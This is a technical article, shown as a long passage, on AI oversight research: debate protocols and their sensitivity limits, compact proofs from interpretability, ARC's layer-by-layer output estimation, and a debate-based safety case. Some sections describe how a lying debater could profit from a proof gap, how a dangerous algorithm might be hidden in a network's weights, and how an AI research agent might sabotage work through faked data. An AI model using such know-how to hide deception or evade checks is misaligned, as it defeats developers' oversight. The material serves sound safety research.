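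The number of human judgments the judge needs grows like K², and the debaters' work grows like K²·T·log T. The judge must estimate the disputed probability to within roughly 1/K, and halving the error of an estimate takes four times as many answers. Ignoring constant factors, an argument of 10,000 steps needs 100 judgments if K is 10 and 10,000 if K is 100, as many as checking every step would take. The method therefore saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. A procedure that requires a "yes" at every step fails this condition when the judgments are nearly certain, because K is then close to the number of judgments.

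The constant factors are also large. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written asks raters the disputed question about 20 million times. The theorem describes how this number grows, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The protocol reaches the right result with at least 60 per cent probability, and developers can raise this by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

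The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. It defines the right answer by those judgments, so an honest debater has to reproduce any mistake that most raters make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work when human judgment is wrong on some questions.

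## How the sensitivity of an argument limits the depth of a debate

A challenger who guesses at every level finds a single hidden flaw with probability 1/q^d, but not every argument fails because of a single flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical method is sound because most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it, and she counts 66 that do. If the true number is below 50, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a paper she misjudged, even if he doesn't know which ones are bad. If she had counted only 50 supporting papers, one mistake could have changed the outcome, and his chance could have been as low as one in 50.

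Li and colleagues use a version of this example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). Bob's chance depends on how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn the main claim. The paper measures this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ (rho), which determines how deep a debate can go before the search for a flaw becomes hopeless.

### Measuring the sensitivity of a rule

A rule computes the answer to the main claim from the answers to q subclaims. Its fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the largest factor by which it can magnify the subclaims' individual error probabilities. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. For small ε, some joint distribution of errors reaches this limit exactly.

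To calculate ρ, start from the answers that Alice claims. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all of them are reversed together, change the result. In the example with 66 supporting papers, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0, and solve this linear program:

maximize Σ w_B, subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain subclaim i, for every i

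The maximum is ρ. The weights describe a pattern of errors in which, with probability ε·w_B, exactly the answers in block B are wrong. The constraint keeps every subclaim's error probability at or below ε. The probability of a wrong result is ε times the sum of the weights.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. The dual here gives each subclaim a weight t_i of at least 0 and minimizes the sum of the weights, subject to the weights in every sensitive block adding up to at least 1. Any weights that meet these conditions give an upper bound on the error. A wrong result requires every answer in some sensitive block to be wrong, so the wrong answers must have a total weight of at least 1. The probability of a wrong result is therefore at most the expected total weight of the wrong answers, which is at most ε times the sum of all the weights. Setting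 every t_i to 1 gives the ordinary union bound, so solving the dual amounts to finding the best weighted union bound.

An AND requires every subclaim to be true, so when all q subclaims are true, each one is a sensitive block by itself. All q blocks can have weight 1, so ρ = q. For a majority vote, ρ is the number of subclaims in favour divided by the number that would have to change to reverse the result.

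| Rule and claimed answers | Answers that must change | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| AND of 10, all true | 1 | 10 |
| Majority of 99, 50 in favour | 1 | 50 |
| Majority of 99, 66 in favour | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99, all in favour | 50 | 2.0 |
| Majority of 3, all in favour | 2 | 1.5 |

With two thirds in favour, ρ approaches 4 as the number of voters grows, and 4 is the figure that Li and colleagues use.

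### Why a vote can magnify errors

A three-way vote lowers an error rate of ε to about 3ε² when errors are independent, for example from 0.01 to 0.0003. But ρ for a unanimous three-way vote is 1.5, so when errors are correlated the majority can be wrong with probability 0.015, which is higher than the 0.01 error rate of a single answer.

This happens if errors always come in pairs. Suppose that the first and second answers are wrong on 0.5 per cent of questions, the first and third on another 0.5 per cent, and the second and third on another 0.5 per cent. Each answer is wrong on 1 per cent of questions, but the majority is wrong on 1.5 per cent, because each error coincides with exactly one other, the fewest needed to make the majority wrong.

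Adding voters makes the worst case slightly worse. With 99 unanimous voters, ρ is 1.98, because errors can occur in groups of exactly 50, a bare majority. Voting also doesn't reduce the worst-case sensitivity of an AND. If an argument needs ten subclaims and a three-way vote settles each one, the sensitivity is 10 × 1.5 = 15. When each vote has a 1 per cent chance of error, voting reduces the chance of a wrong conclusion from about 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent if the errors are independent, but raises it from 10 per cent to 15 per cent under the worst correlation.

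If a rule's answer can be reversed at all, its ρ is at least 1. If all the answers in any sensitive block are wrong together with probability ε, and no other errors occur, then no subclaim's error probability exceeds ε, but the result is still wrong with probability ε. So no step in the basic recurrence is a contraction, and the error bound can at best stay level from one depth to the next. Von Neumann's circuits could keep errors low at any depth because their gates failed independently, but a guarantee that covers every correlation cannot assume independence.

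### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, uses this sensitivity to address the problem of hidden flaws. Bob no longer has to say which subclaim is false. He only estimates probabilities, and Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong. In the corrected version of July 2026, a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the claim is true.
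2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's last estimate was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the subclaims, including how they are correlated. Random draws from his estimates, combined by the agreed rule, show what they imply for the main claim.
4. Alice gains if this differs from his last estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
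5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim as the new main claim.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the draws. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger when Bob's first estimate is closer to her answer.

The reward per unit of error grows by a factor of ρ each round. Suppose ρ is 4, the debate has one level of subclaims, and Alice's claim is true, but Bob gives it a probability of only 0.2, an error of 0.8. If he then admits that all the subclaims are true, he contradicts his first estimate by 0.8. If he doubts the subclaims to stay consistent, he must be off by at least 0.2 on one of them, because the rule magnifies errors at most fourfold, and Alice picks that one. With a reward per unit of error of 1/4 in the first of these rounds and 1 in the last, she gains at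 least 0.2 either way. Without the growth, Bob could shrink his error at each level and lose less and less for it.

The same calculation works at any depth. Let e(k) be Bob's error on the current claim when k levels remain. His estimates for the subclaims imply an error of at most ρ·e(k−1) on that claim, because Alice always picks the subclaim on which he is furthest off. Her expected gain in the round is at least

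(e(k) − ρ·e(k−1))/ρ^k = e(k)/ρ^k − e(k−1)/ρ^(k−1)

When these gains are added over all the rounds, including the last, everything cancels except e(d)/ρ^d. The starting reward adds (1 − e(d))/ρ^(d+1). Whatever Bob does, an honest Alice therefore expects at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

This part of the guarantee, called completeness, requires that Alice know the correct answer to every subclaim that can come up and that every step of her argument have a sensitivity of at most ρ.

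The other part, soundness, limits the reward Alice can earn by lying. It needs neither condition, so the limit holds even for delicate arguments, which can make an honest Alice lose. Averaged over the questions in training, her expected reward is at most the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η (eta). If she lies on 30 per cent of questions and η is small enough, she earns about 30 per cent less than the honest minimum.

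Bob can limit a liar's reward even when nobody can find the flaw. In the factoring example, Alice claims that a number is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of her ten statements about the ranges is false, but not which one. He considers each equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 0.9 probability of being true, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. If Alice can't locate the factor either, she can't tell whether any of his estimates is too high or too low, so she gains nothing on average.

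### Bob's computing cost and an error in the first version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find such estimates with limited computation. The proof corrects his estimates step by step. If Alice's strategy can detect errors in them with an average advantage above δ, her choices show which way to move the estimates. The number of corrections needed grows as 1/δ², and Bob's final strategy must carry out all of them.

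To make lying unprofitable, the total advantage left to Alice must be well below the reward for honesty, which is 1/ρ^(d+1) at depth d. Bob's computation grows as the inverse square of this reward, so if ρ is 4, each extra level cuts the reward to a quarter and multiplies his computation by 16. At depth 5, the reward is 1/4,096 and the corresponding factor in Bob's computation is about 17 million. His computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per claim, because he has to consider every combination of true and false answers, so the protocol is practical only for narrow trees.

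The proof shows only that a suitable strategy for Bob exists. Nobody can run the construction directly, because each correction uses the true answers, so training has to find a similar strategy. The right strategy for Bob also depends on Alice's, so developers should update Bob several times for every update to Alice. In a discussion of the protocol, Geoffrey Irving added that Bob needs access to whatever Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to steer an argument in ways that Bob cannot counter.

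The first version, from June 2025, appeared to offer much more. Its main theorem required every level of an argument to at least halve the errors it receives, and the paper proposed building such arguments by voting over independent evidence. Beth Barnes objected to this condition in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary for other researchers. As Barnes understood it, the condition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps.

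The proof that a debater cannot gain by lying also had a gap. The protocol drew answers to the subclaims one at a time, and Bob's estimate for each could depend on the earlier draws. The proof did not account for the effect of those draws on the estimate that Alice later challenged.

For example, suppose Alice's claim depends on a three-way vote among subclaims and is false because exactly two of them are false, but nobody knows which two. Each subclaim then has a one in three chance of being true. Bob knows the main claim is false, so he always says exactly two subclaims are false. If the random draw makes the first one true, he has to call the second certainly false. Alice picks the second, says his estimate is too low, and gains 1/3 on average, because it is still true one time in three. If the draw makes the first one false, his estimate for the second rises to 1/2. She says this is too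 high and gains 1/6 on average. Across both cases, lying earns her an average of 2/9 of a unit in the final round, even though Bob understands the situation as well as anyone could.

The corrected version judges Bob by his overall probability for each subclaim, here 1/3, so Alice gains nothing. This also removes the contraction, because each overall probability can be nearly right while the errors are correlated in the worst possible way, so ρ cannot fall below 1. The new version allows an AND of ten subclaims, which the old one excluded, with ρ = 10, but the honest reward then falls tenfold with every level.

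### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

The October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, who include Jonah Brown-Cohen, is simpler. The two sides agree on a limit for ρ in advance. At each level, Alice breaks her current claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. Bob solves the dual program for her answers and does one of two things:

- If the sensitivity is above the limit, Alice loses at once.
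- Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight t_i, and the debate continues with Alice's answer to it.

At the bottom, a person answers the final question, and Alice wins only if her answer matches.

The proof that this works follows a false claim down the tree. Alice's stated answers must support her claim under the agreed rule, or she loses immediately. The true answers lead to the opposite result. The subclaims on which her answers differ from the truth therefore form a sensitive block. By the definition of the dual, the weights in that block add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of her false answers with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which they are. Her answer to the new claim is then false as well, and the same argument applies one level down. After d levels,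 he has caught her with probability at least

ρ^(−d)

If the limit differs between levels, the same reasoning gives one divided by the product of the limits. For an argument with four majority votes at ρ = 4 and one AND of ten, the product is 4⁴ × 10 = 2,560, so the result is 1/2,560.

For 99 papers with 66 in favour, the dual weights are 1/17 for each supporting paper and 0 for the rest, so Bob samples only from the papers Alice counts in her favour. If every claim at five levels has this form, the tree has 99^5 final claims, or about 9.5 billion. With a limit of ρ = 4, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates raise that probability to 99 per cent. At ten minutes each, they would take one judge roughly five working months, so repeating them for every training question would still take a lot of the judge's time.

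This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for every individual question rather than on average, and each side has an honest strategy that works whatever the other does. Bob only needs to understand how the subclaims support the claim. For a simple rule such as a majority, he can write down the weights immediately. A complicated rule may have up to 2^q sensitive blocks, so solving the dual program could take a long time.

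An honest debater can lose under this protocol. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the method, Alice's claim is true but has ρ = 50, so she loses. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because human judgments are fuzzy and a conclusion that depends on every one of them deserves suspicion.

Whether most true claims have a sturdier argument is an empirical question. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in the OpenAI experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, but also expected exceptions. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples may translate a sentence correctly but have no short, stable argument for the translation. Barnes therefore did not think the theory should much change anyone's view of how serious a problem hidden flaws are for debate.

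### A matching lower limit

Li and colleagues also prove that no method of questioning the human judge can do much better than Bob's sampling. Their result covers any checker, even one that sees the whole tree of subclaims, talks to Alice without limit, and chooses each question based on earlier answers. If every rule in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers, a checker that is right 90 per cent of the time needs at least 0.8·ρ^d human judgments. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the minimum is 820 judgments. Bob's sampling method needs a few thousand, and both numbers grow in proportion to 4^d.

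The proof constructs a change in the human judgments that reverses the main answer but that the checker will probably miss. Suppose the checker asks m questions. The original linear program provides a way to choose a sensitive block at random so that each subclaim is in it with probability at most 1/ρ. Combining the rules of d levels multiplies their sensitivities, so each final question is in the combined block with probability at most ρ^(−d). A random block therefore contains at most m·ρ^(−d) of the checker's questions on average, and at least one particular block must also meet this bound. If the judgments in that block were reversed, the checker would see no difference until it asked about one of them. With m = 100, ρ = 4 and d = 5, the probability that it asks about one is less than 10 per cent.

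Two conditions are essential. The final questions must all be different, because if ten final subclaims depend on the same question, one judgment settles them all. Human judgment must also be a black box, meaning the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another.

The theorem counts Bob and the judge as a single checker, so it does not require a person to answer 820 questions. If Bob can predict human judgments well, he can do most of the checking himself, as in doubly-efficient debate.

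The table shows how many debates it takes on average to catch one lie if Bob has only the minimum chance of ρ^(−d).

| Rule at every level | ρ | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 | Final claims at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way vote, unanimous | 1.5 | 8 | 58 | 3,325 | 3.5 billion |
| Majority of 99, two thirds in favour | 4 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1.1 trillion | 8 × 10³⁹ |
| AND of 10, all true | 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |

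In the first two rows, debate takes far less work than checking every final claim, but the number of debates needed still grows exponentially with depth. A million debates are enough to reach depth 34 with ρ = 1.5, depth 9 with ρ = 4 and depth 6 with ρ = 10. Ten times as many debates would add five or six levels with ρ = 1.5 and one level with ρ = 10.

### Shallower trees and machine-checked steps

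The limit applies to the checking of one given tree. Alice may be able to defend the same claim with a different one.

For majority votes, Bob catches lies more often in a wide and shallow tree, because ρ stays near 4 however many voters there are. A tree of two levels with about 97,500 subclaims under each claim has as many final claims as five levels of 99, and Bob catches a lie in about one debate in 16. But Alice has to write down and answer about 195,000 subclaims per debate, compared with 495 in the deeper tree. Few questions also have the tens of thousands of separate, directly relevant pieces of evidence that such a wide tree needs. For an AND, rearranging the same final claims into a wider tree doesn't change how often Bob catches a lie, because ρ equals the number of subclaims under each claim and ρ^d is always the number of final claims.

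Formal proof can remove some of the most sensitive parts of an argument. A deduction of 1,000 steps is an AND with ρ = 1,000, the kind of argument that Bob would reject. If Alice writes the deduction in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so Bob does not have to sample any. If the deduction rests on three premises that need human judgment, only an AND of those three is left to debate. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what Alice says it means. Formal proof works better for mathematics and computer code than for a claim about whether a study was well designed.

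### Using robustness or structure in the judgments

Both protocols described so far need two AI systems of similar ability. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask when a single system can instead prove its answer to a weak checker. They consider computations that query an outside source many times, such as human judgment or a large database. No proof method works for all such computations, because when the result depends on every answer from the source, the checker has to verify every answer.

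Their first solution is for robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the answers are wrong. (Here ε is a share of the answers and not a probability.) The most efficient version has three steps:

1. The AI system writes down every question and answer, and sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the whole list.
2. It proves that the claimed result follows from the list. This proof is short even if the list is very long.
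3. The checker names some positions at random, the system reveals those entries, and the checker compares each answer with the outside source.

If ε is 1 per cent, 459 random checks have at least a 99 per cent chance of finding an error in any list with more than 1 per cent wrong answers. If the share of wrong answers is smaller, the result is still correct. The number of checks does not depend on the length of the list, but the system still has to carry out the entire computation.

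This version assumes the system cannot break the cryptography. Another version is secure even against a system with unlimited computing power, but the number of checks grows linearly with the number of levels at which questions depend on earlier answers. This linear growth might seem to contradict the exponential limit of Li and colleagues.

The two results agree because robustness describes the computation as a whole. Li and colleagues note that an ε-robust computation has an overall sensitivity of at most roughly 1/ε, so the ε that a tree can tolerate shrinks exponentially as levels are added. Five levels with a sensitivity of 4 each have an overall sensitivity of 1,024, so such a tree can't tolerate a share of wrong answers much above one in 1,024. A tree with five levels of 99 papers, 66 of them in favour, tolerates even less, because about 1.4 million wrong answers at the bottom, or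 one in 6,700, can reverse the result. Uniform spot checks would therefore need thousands of questions, several times as many as Bob's weighted sampling, which skips the subclaims that Alice already concedes.

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional independent errors, but it does not by itself make a sensitive argument robust in their sense. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 answers all being right, one wrong answer in 1,000 can overturn it. If three people answer each question, two wrong answers in 3,000, a smaller share, are enough. The sensitivity rises from 1,000 to 1,500, for the same reason that a vote on each subclaim raised it from 10 to 15.

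The second solution needs no robustness and only one question to the outside source, but it assumes that the source's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so comparing them at one random point from a large enough range will almost certainly show that they differ. The AI system commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. Even one wrong answer makes the second polynomial disagree with the source at almost every point. This sensitivity helps the checker, since a single random check will almost certainly catch the error.

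A database can be converted into this form, so the method could verify a computation that looks up millions of entries. Human judgment is harder to handle because the random point usually lies between the original questions, where the polynomial has a value but there is no question for a person to answer. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards sources that a simple machine-learning model could imitate. Li and colleagues agree that progress beyond ρ^d requires giving up the black box in some way, but they doubt that the classical methods will carry over, because one would essentially have to "read the code" behind a person's judgment.

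## Proofs built from an understanding of a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability researchers inspect a neural network's weights to try to work out which algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of this kind into proofs that a small network answers correctly at least a stated share of the time. They judged each explanation by how much computation its proof takes and how close the proven minimum is to the network's real accuracy.

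### Finding the largest of four numbers

The researchers trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention layer and no feed-forward blocks. On average, their output is correct for 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The networks learned a two-step algorithm. Attention first gives each number a weight, which grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by 1. With the input 12, 40, 7, 38, the number 40 receives about 92 per cent of the weight and 38 receives nearly all the rest. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to these weights, so 40 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues worked this out for one network and confirmed by measurement that it fits the others.

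Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a theorem that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The bound therefore holds even if the explanation of how the network works is mistaken, though it may be too low to be useful. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

The longest of the 102 proof strategies runs the network on every input. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of several wrong numbers does no more harm than the worst of them alone. This strategy therefore only has to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The shortest strategies use the whole explanation of how the network works. Numbers well below the largest receive little weight, so these strategies group them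 together and count each as doing as much harm as the worst in the group.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction for shared terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Cheapest treatment of attention and the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

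The direct path carries the last number past the attention layer and contributes almost nothing to the answer. The final strategy saves no operations at this size, but parts of the computation it requires would grow more slowly in a larger network.

Correcting for shared terms doubles the guarantee. Suppose one part of a score equals y and another equals −y plus a tiny remainder, where y lies between 0 and 10. The separate worst cases are 0 and about −10, so the bound on their sum is about −10. But y cannot be 0 and 10 at once, and the true sum is always close to 0. The correction moves the −y into the first part, where it cancels y, before taking the worst cases. Interval analysis likewise ignores the dependence between a controller and its system.

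Even with this correction, a guarantee of 70.2 per cent allows about 370 times as many mistakes as the networks make. The guarantee was higher for networks that fit the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. A loose bound can therefore show that an explanation is incomplete.

### How small remainders produce a useless bound

The attention scores for all pairs of numbers come from multiplying four matrices. The result is very simple, with one direction about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the whole product by that one direction causes only a small error, but finding the direction this way means working with the product. A shorter proof would simplify each of the four matrices separately:

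1. Split each matrix into its strongest direction, which the explanation covers, and a small remainder, which it does not.
2. Multiply out the four sums. This gives 16 terms, and 15 of them contain at least one remainder.
3. Bound those 15 terms. The proof uses the size of each remainder but has no information about how it lines up with the other matrices. It therefore has to assume that every matrix stretches the incoming error as much as it can, and that all 15 errors push in the same direction.

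If each main part has size 1 and each remainder has size 0.1, the bound on the total error is 1.1⁴ − 1, or about 0.46. For a chain of 50 such matrices, it would be about 116. The bound again uses the product of spectral norms, this time applied to the unexplained part of the network.

Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors. In their networks, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial. Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors mostly do not compound, but would also give up the saving in computation.

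A better explanation may not help, because the remainders may have no pattern to explain. Suppose a remainder is a random matrix with 32 rows and columns that can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.1. It turns a typical vector of length 1 into one of length about 0.05, whose component along any direction chosen in advance is typically only about 0.009. Random directions seldom line up, so there is good reason to expect small errors, but this does not prove anything about four particular matrices. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the noise does not compound.

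### Later work on other tasks

Gross and colleagues also tested their method on 604 networks trained on lists of other lengths. Later papers applied related ideas to different tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that combine two operations into one, such as two ways of shuffling a deck of cards. Earlier researchers had produced two explanations of these networks, which contradict each other, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations*. The 2024 paper proposes a third explanation and supports it with compact proofs for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which it could not obtain a bound did not fit the explanation.

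*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies the feed-forward layer of a network that does modular addition, which works like a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The networks of Gross and colleagues lacked this kind of layer. One earlier analysis explained every part of such a network except the feed-forward layer, and another described the layer only by trying every input. The paper explains the layer as a form of numerical integration.

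All these networks are tiny compared with a language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to compare explanations, but write that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

### Rounding errors as a precedent

Numerical analysts have long dealt with small errors that have no obvious pattern. As in the earlier example of multiplying two lists, the worst-case bound for n additions grows like n and the probabilistic one like √n. If each addition can be off by up to u, and its error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, the total exceeds

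√(2 ln(2/δ)) · √n · u

with probability at most δ. For 10,000 additions and a δ of one in a million, this is about 540u, compared with a worst case of 10,000u.

For decades, it was a rule of thumb that rounding error grows like √n, until Higham and Mary turned it into a theorem. *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (Hallman, 2021) extended the result to longer sums. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, the worst-case bound stops being informative at about 256 numbers, while Hallman's bound remains informative up to about 810, even with a very small failure probability. In his experiments, the bound was about ten times too high but grew at the same rate as the actual error.

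The theorem assumes that errors average zero, which is not always true of ordinary rounding. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can store only even whole numbers. A program that starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Over a thousand additions, the last 744 each produce an error of 1 in the same direction.

Stochastic rounding solves this by rounding 257 to 256 or 258 with equal probability. The errors then average zero by design, and the √n bound holds without further assumptions about them.

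### Treating unexplained parts as unrelated

Gross and colleagues suggest that similarly switching from the worst case to the typical case might overcome compounding errors in networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped fund their work, has been developing this idea since before their paper. ARC's heuristic arguments produce a best guess rather than a bound. Researchers treat two quantities as unrelated until they find a reason to connect them, and then revise the estimate.

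Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one directly would take about 10¹⁸ test runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, as ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out. In the worst case, the three conditions always occur together, and the probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate that assumes independence. Copies of one AI model, for instance, can make the same mistakes on the same inputs.

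### Estimating a network's output layer by layer

ARC published its most developed method in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network of weight matrices and activation functions. The inputs and weights are both drawn at random from a normal distribution, so the networks are untrained.

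The usual method, Monte Carlo sampling, runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. Wu and colleagues instead calculate how the distribution of values changes from one layer to the next, using cumulants to describe it. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. Their method tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K and ignores nearly all higher ones.

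Suppose two neurons apply ReLU to independent standard normal inputs, and a third neuron takes twice the first output minus the second and applies ReLU again. Before this last ReLU, the value has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 1.70. Treating it as normal gives an average output of 0.74, while the correct answer is 0.65. Including the third-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.72, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.69. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up hundreds of values, so the sum is much closer to normal. The correct answer also depends on covariances, and would be 0.40 if the first two neurons received the same input.

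For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor of n, the network's width. This holds on average over random weights and when the required error is small enough. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimized the code.

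Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the network's output, is at most

c·(L/n)^K

where L is the number of hidden layers and c depends only on K. If they are right, the error bound grows as a power of depth and not exponentially. With K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply the bound by eight, and doubling the width would cancel the increase.

Depth is still the method's main weakness, and ARC acknowledges that its techniques "break down as the depth grows". In 2026 it launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to find better techniques. The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. To give cumulant methods a better chance, the organizers made the second phase's networks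 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which cuts the depth-to-width ratio L/n from 1/8 to 1/64.

The method has its largest advantage on rare events, which matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output neuron's value exceeds a high threshold. With 5,695 samples, Monte Carlo is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, the new method had a relative error below 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times smaller than that.

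This accuracy guarantee is weaker than that of a compact proof, which holds for the particular network it examines. The theorem of Wu and colleagues limits the average squared error over random networks, so at most 1 per cent of them can have a squared error more than 100 times the limit. The theorem does not identify which ones. It also gives no guarantee for a trained network, because training does not choose weights at random.

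### When training makes the errors line up

Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce one loss, so it can create the relations that a heuristic argument assumes are absent. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that specific high-order relations, which the current method ignores, can become much more important in a trained network. Stochastic rounding doesn't help, because it lets the programmer control the rounding but not the weights, which gradient descent sets.

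A wrong presumption of independence can cause a large error. Suppose a network returns 1 for every input, but a simple heuristic argument gives an average of 0. If an ARC-style estimator checked 100 inputs and found a 1 each time, it would still estimate an average of almost 0, because it has no explanation that connects those inputs to the rest. Sampling would give the correct answer, 1.

Deliberate deception is even harder to handle. A dangerous plan could be spread over many neurons that each look harmless, so ARC wants to divide a network into simple pieces that also "can't conspire". But most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a dangerous algorithm were hidden this well in a network's weights, no efficient analysis of the finished weights would find it.

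ARC replies that a badly wrong independence assumption always has an explanation, which someone can give to the estimator as advice. For the network that always returns 1, the advice would be the reason it does so. ARC also proposes to collect this advice during training, by recording each new structure as it enters the weights. Scrambling can hide a structure in the finished network, but an observer may still be able to see it form. ARC hopes that finding the explanation will take no more computation than training the network, which would at most roughly double the total computation.

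So far this is mostly a research plan. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained, but it had not solved even that case. In its account of its current research, ARC admits that it does not fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using such structure.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's new executive director describes the programme as two bets. The first, which the director considers very likely, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The second, which the director gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. The director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

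## Adding up doubt in a written safety case

A developer who uses a theorem about debate to argue that a particular AI system is safe to use must also show that training produced the behaviour the theorem describes, that the human judges are reliable enough, and that the system will not get worse once people start using it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how such claims could fit together in a safety case.

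The hypothetical system is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. Developers send a question to an offline data centre, where the agent spends about 12 hours doing work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back a kind of research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The main concern is sabotage, such as faked data or a misleading experiment. A second copy of the model, which advises developers but cannot run code, needs its own similar safety case.

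### Four claims that must all hold

The top claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes. For the agent, it rests on four key claims.

| Key claim | Evidence needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better with a different policy | A proof that such debaters can exist with realistic computing power, signs that training has levelled off, and a guarantee that the debaters are not holding back | Nobody knows how to obtain that guarantee |
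| At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as checking the whole tree of arguments, and trials that measure the judges' errors | Judges may share biases that nobody has noticed |
| During use, the error rate stays below ε, which is slightly larger than ε′ | Continued training on debates about the agent's answers and actions | This works only if a few mistakes do little harm |
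| An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a calculation of how many the agent can take | Subtle sabotage could build up over many runs |

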